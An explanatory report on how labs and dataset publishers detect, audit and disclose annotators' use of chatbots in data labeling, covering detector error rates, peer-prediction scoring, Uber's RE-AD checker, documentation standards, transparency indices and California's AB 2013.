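A project's rules can be impossible to enforce with a detector. Mercor lets annotators use a chatbot to fix their grammar. Under a rule that allowed AI only for polishing, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged 54% of the permitted sentences in Dycke and colleagues' data, and Pangram 60%. Whether a sentence breaks such a rule depends on what the writer asked the chatbot to do, but a detector analyzes only the sentence. The same problem occurs in Arabic. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the detector Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8% of untouched human articles, but 88% after the models Mistral or Gemma-3 had lightly polished them.

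Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce the number of human texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. However, requiring agreement also lets more AI text through. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 news articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated.

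Requiring two detectors to agree may give less protection to people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) revisits a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on three at most. When the researchers used AI to improve the essays, the average false-positive rate fell from about 61% to 11.6%. Those detectors are old, but a vendor with many such annotators should test current ones on its own workers' writing before trusting a flag from two of them.

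A false accusation can change how an honest person writes. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says a prospective client's AI detectors flagged a sample she wrote herself. The client said the result didn't decide who got the job. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to seem more human. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that the company's AI detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts, and many annotators' justifications are only a sentence or two.

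AI-text detectors don't work on multiple-choice labels because they rely on patterns in wording. The answer "B" is the same whether the annotator spent ten minutes on it or copied it from ChatGPT, so any evidence of copying has to come from comparing many labels by several people.

### Crediting only the agreement a model doesn't explain

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that comparison without knowing the right answers. The method builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's.

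Counting how often annotators agree isn't enough to audit their labels. If only 5% of comments are toxic, two annotators who always answer "not toxic" agree every time. An older method, correlated agreement, takes how often two annotators' labels match on the same item and subtracts how often they match on different items. Annotators who always answer "not toxic" match equally often in both cases, so they score zero. But two annotators who copy the same model match more often on the same item than on different ones, so they still score well.

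Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the buyer to label the items with a model too, and then compare annotators only within groups of items to which the model gave the same label. Suppose the model answers "yes" on 50 items. Two honest annotators, A and B, answer as follows:

| | B answers yes | B answers no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A answers yes | 38 | 2 |
| A answers no | 2 | 8 |

Each answers "no" on 10 items. If they did so at random, they would both pick "no" on about two of the same items, but they do so on eight. Their covariance, which measures this excess, is:

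8/50 − (10/50 × 10/50) = 0.12

The model's label was "yes" on every item, so it can't explain the excess. A and B must have responded to something in the items. Two copyists always answer "yes", so their covariance is 0/50 − (0 × 0) = 0, even though they agree perfectly. Pairing A with a copyist also gives zero, as does, on average, pairing A with someone who answers "no" on 10 random items.

The full method handles any small set of labels. For each label k that the model gives, it estimates how much more often two annotators give the answers a and b to the same item than chance would predict:

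Δ(a, b | k) = P(a, b | k) − P(a | k) × P(b | k)

The two answers count as a match if Δ is positive. An annotator gains a point when their answer matches a colleague's on the same item, and loses a point when it matches the colleague's answer on another item in the group. The method averages these points within each group and weights the groups by size. A and B match 92% of the time on the same item and would match 68% of the time on different items, so they score 0.92 − 0.68 = 0.24, with 0.12 from "no" and 0.12 from "yes". The copyists match every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

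Now suppose the model is right about all 50 items, and A and B read each one carefully and answer "yes". Their covariance is also zero, and their labels look the same as the copyists'. If the model is wrong about two items and both annotators notice, their covariance is still only 2/50 − (2/50 × 2/50), or about 0.04. Honest annotators' scores therefore shrink as the model improves, so a low score doesn't prove copying.

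A high score doesn't show that the annotators are right, either. If A and B misread the instructions in the same way and wrongly answered "no" on those eight items, they would still get 0.12. The only annotator to spot a problem gets no credit for it, because no colleague gives the same answer.

### What the method assumes and guarantees

The theory assumes that the items are similar and unrelated to each other, that several people label each one, and that the buyer's standard is careful human judgement. It also assumes that a person's careful answer and a model's answer are related only because both depend on the truth. Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees.

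The stronger guarantee covers every way of cheating. It needs the buyer's model labels to account for nearly everything in the copied ones. Once you know the buyer's label, an annotator's copied label should reveal almost nothing more about the truth (up to an error ε₁ for one annotator and ε₂ for the other). Two annotators' copied labels should also be almost unrelated once you know both the truth and the buyer's label (up to an error ε). If there are m possible labels, no strategy can then beat honest work by more than:

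(ε + ε₁ + ε₂) × m² + (ε₁ + ε₂) × m³

This bound is loose. With yes-or-no labels and errors of only 0.02 each, it is 0.56, more than twice A and B's score, so the guarantee would be useless to a buyer.

The weaker guarantee covers what the paper calls naive strategies, in which an annotator does some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It holds if, given the buyer's labels, two careful people's answers are more closely related than two copied answers, or than one copied answer and one careful one. Everyone then gets the highest expected score by doing the work.

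The guarantee for naive strategies doesn't cover an annotator who forms an opinion, asks a chatbot and then combines the two. Zhang and colleagues consider such blending complex and impractical for cheats. But people do something close to this when they ask ChatGPT for a second opinion, so the gap may matter more than the researchers suggest.

### Tests with simulated cheaters

The researchers used two existing datasets. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary annotators and two experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale.

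Five models, including GPT-4, first labeled everything three times. The assumptions behind the stronger guarantee failed, since even the labels from two runs of one model remained related after accounting for a third run. The condition for the weaker guarantee generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copyists, except with GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where the labels from two GPT-4 runs were slightly more closely related than those from two people.

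They then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer. The table shows how often an honest annotator scored higher than a cheater when the copied model was GPT-4. Random scores would give 0.50.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
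| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method improved on the older one, correlated agreement, by a little for comments and by a lot for chatbot comparisons, the task closest to what labs buy. It was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials on chatbot comparisons, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or below, which means it ranked cheaters above honest people more often than not. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77.

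A detection method that scores 0.85 isn't accurate enough to justify dismissing people. Suppose the scores it gives to honest and cheating annotators follow bell curves of the same width, and one annotator in ten cheats. A cutoff that flags 57% of the cheaters would also flag 10% of the honest annotators, so about 61% of the people flagged would be honest. The method is better suited to choosing whose work a reviewer should look at first.

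### When the method fails

The buyer has to guess which model the annotators copied. If it isn't sure, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator against every likely model and keeping the lowest score. This worked in simulations where each copyist used one of two models. If copyists are few or each uses a different model, they tend to stand out from the other annotators, and older statistical methods can do better. One such method scored 0.96 against GPT-3.5 copyists on the chatbot comparisons, compared with 0.91 for Zhang and colleagues' method.

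Cost is a smaller obstacle, because the buyer doesn't have to run the model on every item. Using it to label half of them was usually enough to beat correlated agreement.

The method's most serious limitation is that it relies on human judgement as the standard. The paper warns that if models become much better than people at a task, the method may reward shared human mistakes. This is already a realistic concern for many factual questions, and the models tested are far behind current ones. The method is better suited to questions about people's own preferences, such as which reply they find more helpful.

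Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written work, using peer reviews of 500 research papers. GPT-4 reduced each review to 19 verdicts, on matters such as novelty and clarity, and the method removed whatever these had in common with a model-written review. This version worked better than comparing the reviews directly, but it has no mathematical guarantee. Because it compares judgements instead of wording, it might be fairer than a text detector to a doctor who reaches a verdict alone and then has a chatbot translate it.

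Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, they score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores, without any human labels, restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately bad training.

### RE-AD: checking labels while annotators work

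All these audits happen after the annotator has submitted work. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber AI Solutions, Uber's data-labeling business, that compares the work with the instructions while the annotator is still doing it.

A language model first splits the project's guide into individual rules. In a conversation-writing project, ordinary code checks formatting rules, such as 20 to 150 words per message. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks simple rules, such as whether the first message includes a greeting. A larger one, Gemini 3 Pro, checks subjective rules, such as a professional tone. The annotator typically gets feedback in 2.3 seconds and can ignore it.

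Malreddy and colleagues tested the system on artificial data. OpenAI models wrote a guide with 20 rules and conversations that followed it, then broke one rule in each conversation. The system made no errors on formatting rules. For simple rules, it found 82% of the violations, and 91% of its flags were correct. For subjective rules, it found 88% of the violations, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Language models also supplied the answer key for the simple and subjective rules, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between models.

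In a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the problems that RE-AD flagged. The paper calls the other 18% false positives because annotators dismissed them. But annotators can dismiss a correct flag, or accept a wrong one because changing a sentence is easier than disputing the flag. In the artificial test, at most 67% of all flags were correct. If that held in real use, at least 15 of every 100 flags would have been wrong but accepted. The mix of rules may have been easier in real use, and the researchers acknowledge that interface changes and the annotators' growing experience may also have affected the acceptance rate.

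RE-AD wouldn't catch someone who pasted the guide into ChatGPT and submitted the result, because a chatbot is good at following rules about length and greetings. It would probably flag an honest beginner more often.

### Who audits the AI checker

The acceptance rate doesn't cover the violations that RE-AD missed, because annotators can't respond to a flag they never saw. Uber also chose the models, ran the system and reported the results.

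*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset about car features in adverts, relies more on an AI checker. Its creators had a language model relabel 5,440 records and scored 44 annotator accounts against the model's labels. They planned to flag an account only if it scored badly against both the model and other people, but few records had labels from several people, and the rule flagged nobody. They then removed two accounts that scored badly against the model alone, one of which had only six records, and replaced the labels on all 30 of their records with the model's.

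Removing the annotators who disagreed with the model was probably right, because people reviewed every affected record and found clear misreadings, such as linking "Alarm" to a power socket. But this method would not have flagged anyone who had copied the same model. Agreement between the annotators and the model rose slightly after the removals, from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693, as you would expect when the people removed were those who disagreed with it.

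A lab could audit a checker like RE-AD by drawing a random sample of the labels it passed and having experts judge them without seeing its verdicts. If the experts find mistakes in 10 out of 200, the true error rate among passed labels is probably between 3% and 9%. The experts would have to work without a chatbot, but 200 labels are few enough that the lab could have someone in the room to make sure they do.

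## What labs and dataset publishers disclose about AI-assisted labels

A lab that audits its labels can look up how it collected them. Outside researchers and companies that download the labels depend on whatever documentation comes with the dataset. Standard formats for this documentation date to 2018, before annotators had chatbots, and have only recently begun to cover labels that a model suggests and a person approves.

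### What the documentation formats cover

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. Publishers answer questions about why they made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected and labeled it. The questions include who did the work, what the workers earned and whether the labeling software is available. A publisher could truthfully answer "crowd workers," "$12 an hour" and "yes" without mentioning that the software displayed GPT-4's suggestions.

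*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), published five months before ChatGPT's release, is a format for documenting crowdsourced labels that focuses on annotators' individual and collective identities. Knowing annotators' backgrounds helps dataset users interpret labels that reflect the annotators' own judgment. But if several annotators copied the same chatbot, the documentation describes people whose views may be missing from the data.

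Croissant, a newer format, puts the documentation in a file that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added fields for "responsible AI", six of which concern labeling:

| Field | What the publisher enters |
| --- | --- |
| dataAnnotationProtocol | How the labels came about, including the type of workforce and the tasks |
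| dataAnnotationPlatform | The platform or tool that collected labels from people |
| dataAnnotationAnalysis | How individual answers became final labels, and any patterns of disagreement |
| annotationsPerItem | The number of human labels per item |
| annotatorDemographics | Annotators' demographic details |
| machineAnnotationTools | The software used for annotation |

The last field comes closest to covering AI assistance, but MLCommons's examples are programs that do the labeling themselves by finding concepts or names in a text. A publisher could enter "GPT-4" there whether the model had suggested every label, drafted 1% of them or only checked the finished work.

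The count of human labels can also mislead. In the MIT experiment, five people labeled each quote, so the entry would be 5 for both the control group and the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions, although only the control group's five judgments were independent. A careful publisher could explain this in the protocol field, which accepts any text. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which presents these fields, treats annotators' instructions, devices and demographics as crucial for judging the quality of labels.

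Bridge2AI, a US program for biomedical datasets, has a format with a field for machine tools, like Croissant's, and another for the tool's accuracy. Knowing the tool's accuracy helps, but the accuracy of the final labels also depends on how often annotators catch its mistakes. If a tool gets 90% of labels right and annotators approve everything, the final labels are also 90% correct, but if annotators fix four out of five mistakes and don't change any correct labels, the figure rises to 98%.

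### What NeurIPS requires

Publishers are more likely to document their datasets when others refuse data without documentation. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires anyone who submits a dataset to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include a minimum set of responsible-AI fields in the dataset's Croissant metadata file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Leaving out these fields may be grounds for rejection.

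The minimum set does not include the field for machine annotation tools. Authors instead describe each step in making the dataset and the human teams, "synthetic agents" and platforms that carried it out. According to the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for entering this information, authors who used a language model for "initial labelling that human annotators then reviewed" should describe how the model and the annotators worked together, because both affect the quality and bias of the labels. They should also give the model's version and, for crowd workers, the platform and pay arrangements.

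Another required field is a yes-or-no answer on whether the dataset contains synthetic data. It is unclear whether a label that GPT-4 suggested and a person approved counts as synthetic, so two teams that worked the same way could give different answers. Someone searching for datasets without AI content would then find only one of the two datasets.

Reviewers check that the required information is present, and a validation tool checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted. Neither check can show that a description is true, so if annotators secretly used ChatGPT, the authors could fill in every field in good faith and still be wrong.

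The rule also covers only datasets that authors submit to this track. Four popular repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse) generate Croissant files automatically, but these contain only basic fields such as the name, license and file structure. Authors have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves, and someone who uploads a dataset without a conference paper has less reason to do so. NeurIPS found that initial submissions to its earlier datasets track sometimes lacked even basic information such as the license, which is much easier to enter than an account of who approved which label.

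### Five questions for three developers

Research papers on a single tool or dataset can be far more specific than a form. The table applies the same five questions to three papers covered earlier: OpenAI's on CriticGPT, Meta's on SAM 3 and NVIDIA's on HelpSteer3-Preference. Only NVIDIA's came with its training labels.

| Question | OpenAI | Meta | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who labeled? | Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience | Full-time annotators from an unnamed vendor | More than 6,400 annotators from Scale AI and Translated |
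| Which AI tools could they use? | CriticGPT, in some groups | SAM 3's outlines, with AI verifiers doing some of the checks | No language-model tools |
| Can outsiders pick out the AI-assisted labels? | No, the labels are private | No, the training labels are private | No, because officially there are none |
| How did the developer check labels? | A reviewer rechecked a sample, with a median of 14% | The vendor rechecked 10% on average | Filters compared three to five ratings per pair |
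| Who can correct a wrong label? | OpenAI | Meta | NVIDIA, or any user in their own copy |

OpenAI and Meta know what their tools contributed but haven't released the labels. NVIDIA released its labels but can't identify which annotators, if any, broke its ban. Outsiders therefore can't tell from any of the three how much AI assistance changed the labels.

Each paper also covers only one project, but a lab's main chatbot is trained on data from many projects. The chatbot's own documentation may be late or missing. According to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

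Developers can release a model for download without documenting its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released a model with its data and training code. Outsiders can check such data for errors and signs of copying, but they can't recover an AI's suggestions unless someone saved them.

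### Transparency Index scores on data labor

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Some of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team made several others stricter.

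Three indicators concern data labor. For its five largest sources of new human-made data, a company has to disclose:

- what those sources are;
- what instructions it gives the people who produce the data;
- how it pays them, where they are and what labor protections they have.

The paper groups these with nine other indicators under "data acquisition". The group totals limit how many of the three labor points each company can have earned:

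| Company | Data acquisition (out of 12) | Possible labor points (out of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0–3 |
| Google | 4 | 0–3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0–3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0–3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0–2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0–1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each | 0 |

AI21 Labs missed only the point for naming its sources of licensed data, which only IBM earned, so it must have earned all three labor points. OpenAI can have earned at most one of the three, although it buys labels from thousands of contractors.

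A company can earn a point without describing any annotators. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed that they used no human labor to create training data, which is informative but leaves no working conditions to report.

None of the 12 indicators covers the AI tools that annotators use. Human-made data and synthetic data have separate indicators, and a label that a model suggested and a person approved could go under either. IBM's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether its annotators had AI help, unless their instructions mention it.

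Some zeros reflect an explicit refusal to disclose. OpenAI submitted its own answers, and the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research center that publishes the Index, gives "Not disclosed" for which OpenAI products supply training data and how the company notifies those products' users. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index team compiled the answers for Anthropic and five other companies from public documents. A zero for these companies could in principle mean that the team missed something, though every company had a chance to correct its scores.

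According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, to 30% from 74% the year before. NVIDIA was among those that declined, even though its HelpSteer3 paper documents the labeling in detail. The Index can therefore miss good documentation of a single dataset. Its scores also cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, all of which have since been superseded.

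### Datasets that promise human authorship

Some publishers promise that people wrote all of their data without AI. In April 2023, the software company Databricks released databricks-dolly-15k, about 15,000 requests and answers written by more than 5,000 of its employees, who were told not to use generative AI. Other small chatbots had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI's terms restrict how those answers can be used. Databricks wanted a dataset that anyone could use in a commercial product.

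There is reason to believe that most employees complied. They wrote about three entries each on average, they had regular salaries, and their employer knew who they were. But the company also ran a contest that rewarded the top 20 contributors, which gave some employees a reason to work fast.

Outsiders have little way to check the published data for AI use. Each entry has a request, an answer, a category and sometimes a reference text. It has no writer ID, completion time or typing log, so an outsider can't compare one person's entries or look for large blocks of pasted text.

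An AI-text detector could give a rough estimate of how many of Dolly's answers are AI-written. At GPTZero's claimed false-positive rate of 0.08%, it would wrongly flag about 12 of 15,000 human answers. If it flagged 312, roughly 300 answers, or 2% of the dataset, would probably be AI-written. But many of Dolly's answers are too short to classify reliably, and the estimate would leave out any AI text the detector missed. Comparing the answers with what a chatbot writes today wouldn't be conclusive either, because the dataset is public and later chatbots may have trained on it.

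A reliable date can be better evidence that people wrote a dataset than a promise that they did. The EPFL team could trust its summaries from 2019 because workers had written them before ChatGPT existed. A user also needs to know that nobody has altered the file since. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets a publisher record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that no longer matches if even one word changes. A checksum published in 2021 would be strong evidence that a matching file contains no text from ChatGPT. Checksums can't provide this evidence for data written after ChatGPT's release, such as databricks-dolly-15k.

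### AI disclosure in computer science papers

Researchers who publish datasets often also have to disclose their own use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had rules on such disclosure. They asked 109 researchers how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They then examined 13,867 disclosure statements from the ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025 conferences.

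| Use of AI | Average necessity rating | Share of ICLR statements that mention it | Share of EMNLP statements that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic datasets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least. This doesn't prove they hid other uses, since far more papers involve editing than synthetic data. The study didn't count how many authors used AI for each task.

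Of the researchers surveyed, 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements on AI use and 2% of the EMNLP statements. One statement accepting responsibility appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authorship as the explanation, and the detector Pangram flagged the text as AI-generated. Some authors had apparently copied or generated the statement without adapting it to their own paper.

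None of the 21 tasks was labeling data, although Mohapatra and Pruthi themselves used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the disclosure statements and label their contents. They explain this carefully in the body of the paper and report that Gemini had an F1 score of 90.6% against three human annotators on the tasks disclosed in 100 statements. But their own AI disclosure statement, which follows the template they recommend, mentions only the use of Claude Code for programming, so someone who read only the statement would not learn that AI had labeled the study's data.

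The survey also found that people want more disclosure when AI does most of the work. Ratings rose by an average of 0.49 points when the question described low human involvement and fell by 0.44 when it described high involvement. Authors may struggle to judge how involved humans were in AI-assisted labeling. In the MIT experiment's assisted groups, a person approved every label, which sounds like high involvement, but the model's suggestions strongly influenced what they approved.

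The respondents had volunteered for the survey, so they probably care more about disclosure than most researchers do.

### Why labs say little

Competition is one reason companies withhold details about labeling, since a labeling project can reveal what a future model will be able to do. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data. But they argue that these pressures can't explain why IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They attribute much of the difference to each company's own choices.

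This reply is only partly convincing, because IBM may have less to lose from disclosure. Its customers are businesses that want to know what a model was trained on, and IBM estimates that the Granite model in the Index cost about $10 million to build. A lab with a far more expensive model might reasonably fear giving away more.

A lab can disclose useful information about its labels without revealing valuable details such as its tasks and rubrics. For example, it could report that annotators saw a model's suggestion for 30% of its ratings, and that experts who audited those ratings disagreed with 4% of them. A rival couldn't reconstruct a task or a rubric from those two numbers.

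Contracts such as Scale AI's can also limit what a lab discloses. The Index generally still gives a lab the point if it clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. A lab that doesn't have the information can also earn the point by naming the company that does.

Some companies gave weaker reasons. One told the Index team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all do. Another said its staff were too busy.

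Security is a good reason to withhold details such as the hidden test questions and the signs of AI use that reviewers look for, because annotators who knew them could cheat more easily. But publishing the percentage of labels that reviewers rechecked would not help anyone evade a check. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline to disclose other information, yet each describes its protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point for that disclosure.

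A lab may also prefer not to know whether its annotators use AI, because if it learned that some of its labels came from ChatGPT, it could no longer tell OpenAI that it had received them unknowingly. No lab has given this as a reason, but it follows from OpenAI's contract terms. Laws in California, the European Union and China have begun to require some disclosure about training data.

Annotators' privacy deserves the most care. One of MLCommons's examples attaches an annotator's code, gender and age to every label. Suppose a lab hires 50 tax lawyers aged 25 to 64 and publishes these details. Forty ages and two genders make 80 combinations, and if each lawyer is equally likely to have any of them, on average about 54% of the lawyers will have a combination nobody else in the group shares. A colleague who knew the age and gender of one of those lawyers, and knew they had taken part, could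 find every rating they gave.

With ten-year age bands, there would be only eight combinations, and almost nobody would be unique. The lab could also leave out age and gender, since users can learn which AI tool an annotator used without them. A random code, different for each dataset, would still let outsiders compare one person's labels without identifying that person.

Disclosure can expose people in other ways. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors who admit to AI translation may reveal that English isn't their first language, which could bias reviewers against them. Annotators could face the same bias. But they note that an honest statement in advance can protect someone whom a detector flags by mistake.

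### A provenance record for one label

This invented example shows what a useful record might contain. A user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Answer 1 says yes, without any warning. Answer 2 warns that the combination can harm the kidneys but gives the daily limit for over-the-counter ibuprofen as 2,400 milligrams instead of 1,200.

A pharmacist first rates the pair +2 on NVIDIA's scale, where +3 means the second answer is much better. The lab's AI tool then flags the wrong limit and suggests +1. The pharmacist checks the limit, agrees and changes the rating.

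| Entry | Value | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Question 8841 and both answers | Yes |
| Instructions | Rating guide, version 7 | Summary only |
| Annotator | P-0417, a pharmacist whose license the vendor checked | Profession and a random code |
| First rating | +2, before any AI output | Yes |
| AI tool | Model name, version and prompt, all chosen by the lab | Name and version |
| AI output | Suggested +1, with a comment that the daily limit is wrong | Yes |
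| Final rating | +1 | Yes |
| Other AI help | None declared | Yes |
| Review | R-052 approved +1 after seeing the AI comment | Yes, without the reviewer's code |
| Times | First rating 10:04, final rating 10:09, review 10:40 | No |
| Who answers for what | Lab: the tool and the instructions. Vendor: the annotator's identity and the review | Yes |
| Corrections | None so far | Yes |

This record shows the tool's part in the rating, which would be missing if it listed only the final rating and the pharmacist's approval. It also shows that the reviewer had seen the AI comment, so their approval isn't independent evidence that +1 is right.

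MLCommons already provides a way to store most of this. Each entry can be a column in the dataset, with one row per label. The Croissant file links the annotator's column to the label with a standard property, "wasAttributedTo", which can also point to software. That link alone would show only that the pharmacist and the model both contributed to the label. A user also needs the two ratings and the suggestion to see what the model changed.

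Storage would cost almost nothing, since 40,000 records at two kilobytes each would fill 80 megabytes. The first rating would cost more, because the pharmacist has to judge the answers before getting any help. A lab could collect first ratings for only a random sample. If annotators changed their rating in 60 of 500 sampled items, the true rate would probably be between 9% and 15%.

If the lab kept the rating each annotator gave before seeing the tool's comments, it could also correct mistakes with less work. Suppose it learns a year later that this version of the tool often gave outdated dosage limits. If annotators changed 1,200 of 10,000 ratings after seeing the comments, pharmacists could recheck those first. They would still need to sample the other 8,800, because the comments might have made an annotator more confident in a wrong first rating.

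"None declared" is the least reliable entry. The pharmacist could have asked ChatGPT on a phone before giving the first rating, and if the contract bans outside chatbots, they could lose the job for admitting it. A promise not to punish anyone might persuade some annotators to disclose their AI use, but probably not all, since most of the apparent AI users in the Prolific experiment denied it despite such a promise.

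## Disclosure laws in California, the European Union and China

A lab decides whether to keep a record like the pharmacist's. Its legal disclosure duties depend on where it offers its models. California and the European Union both require a public summary of training data, and the European Union also requires more detailed documents for regulators. China also regulates how companies label data.

One example shows how far these disclosure laws reach. A lab pays an annotator to compare two chatbot answers about a tenant's deposit. The annotator pastes both answers into ChatGPT, copies its choice and enters a rating of +2. The project's rules forbid this, but the lab never finds out.

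### California's Assembly Bill 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which became law in September 2024, applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. The law gave these developers until January 1, 2026, to describe their training data on their own websites, and they must do so again before each new release or major update. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, but exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the full text.

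The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets on 12 topics. Five of them could bear on the copied rating:

| Required topic | The lab's likely answer | What the copying changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources or owners of the data | Human trainers, or the lab itself | ChatGPT was also a source |
| Types of labels | Preference ratings | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes | Nothing |
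| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Filters for disagreement | Nothing, unless the lab finds and removes the rating |
| Use of synthetic data generation | Yes | Nothing, because the answer is already yes |

Because of the "or" in the first topic, a lab that wants to keep its vendors' names confidential could arguably name only itself if its contract makes it the owner of the labels it buys.

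An earlier draft of California's law would have required developers to describe each dataset separately, define every category of data in it and give sample values, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April 2024 analysis, *AB 2013*. A reader might then have seen a real rating and the scale behind it. For labels, the final law requires developers to disclose only the "types of labels used". Neither version required them to explain who or what chose a label.

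The definition of synthetic data generation is narrow. It covers "a process in which seed data are used to create artificial data" with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. For example, a hospital generates synthetic data when it creates artificial patient records with ages and illnesses that resemble those of its real patients. The copied rating fits this definition badly. The two answers about the deposit might count as seed data, but a +2 has none of their statistical characteristics. The definition would fit better if the annotator had given ChatGPT a few sample replies and submitted a new one that it wrote in the same style.

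The committee described synthetic data more loosely, as artificially generated data that is "created, rather than collected from real-world events". It also worried about model collapse and cited the jackrabbit example. Anyone with that worry would want to know about ratings copied from ChatGPT. But a court would probably start from the definition in the law, and the committee was analyzing a draft.

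The law is also unclear about ratings that train only a reward model. The disclosure duty covers data used to "train" a system, but the summary must cover datasets used in its "development". A lab could argue that its annotators' ratings trained the reward model and not the chatbot, but it could hardly deny using them to develop the chatbot. The law does define training to include testing and validation, so a lab can't omit comparisons with a rival's chatbot by saying it used them only as a test.

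AB 2013 has no penalty clause. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a committee analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do so. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts decide what counts as one violation. Suppose a million Californians used a chatbot without a proper summary. The maximum penalty could be $2,500 if a court counted the missing summary as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each person affected. Courts have a lot of discretion between those amounts.

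### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long. It lists public data, data from partners, and information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. Its only statement about synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It describes the content as text, images, audio and audiovisual material but doesn't name any types of labels, although the law requires developers to disclose them for labeled datasets.

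Anthropic's posting is more useful on this point. It lists "human preference data" as one of four types of data and "data labeling services" among its sources, according to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* These entries show that people rated answers and outside companies supplied labels, but not whether a model helped those people.

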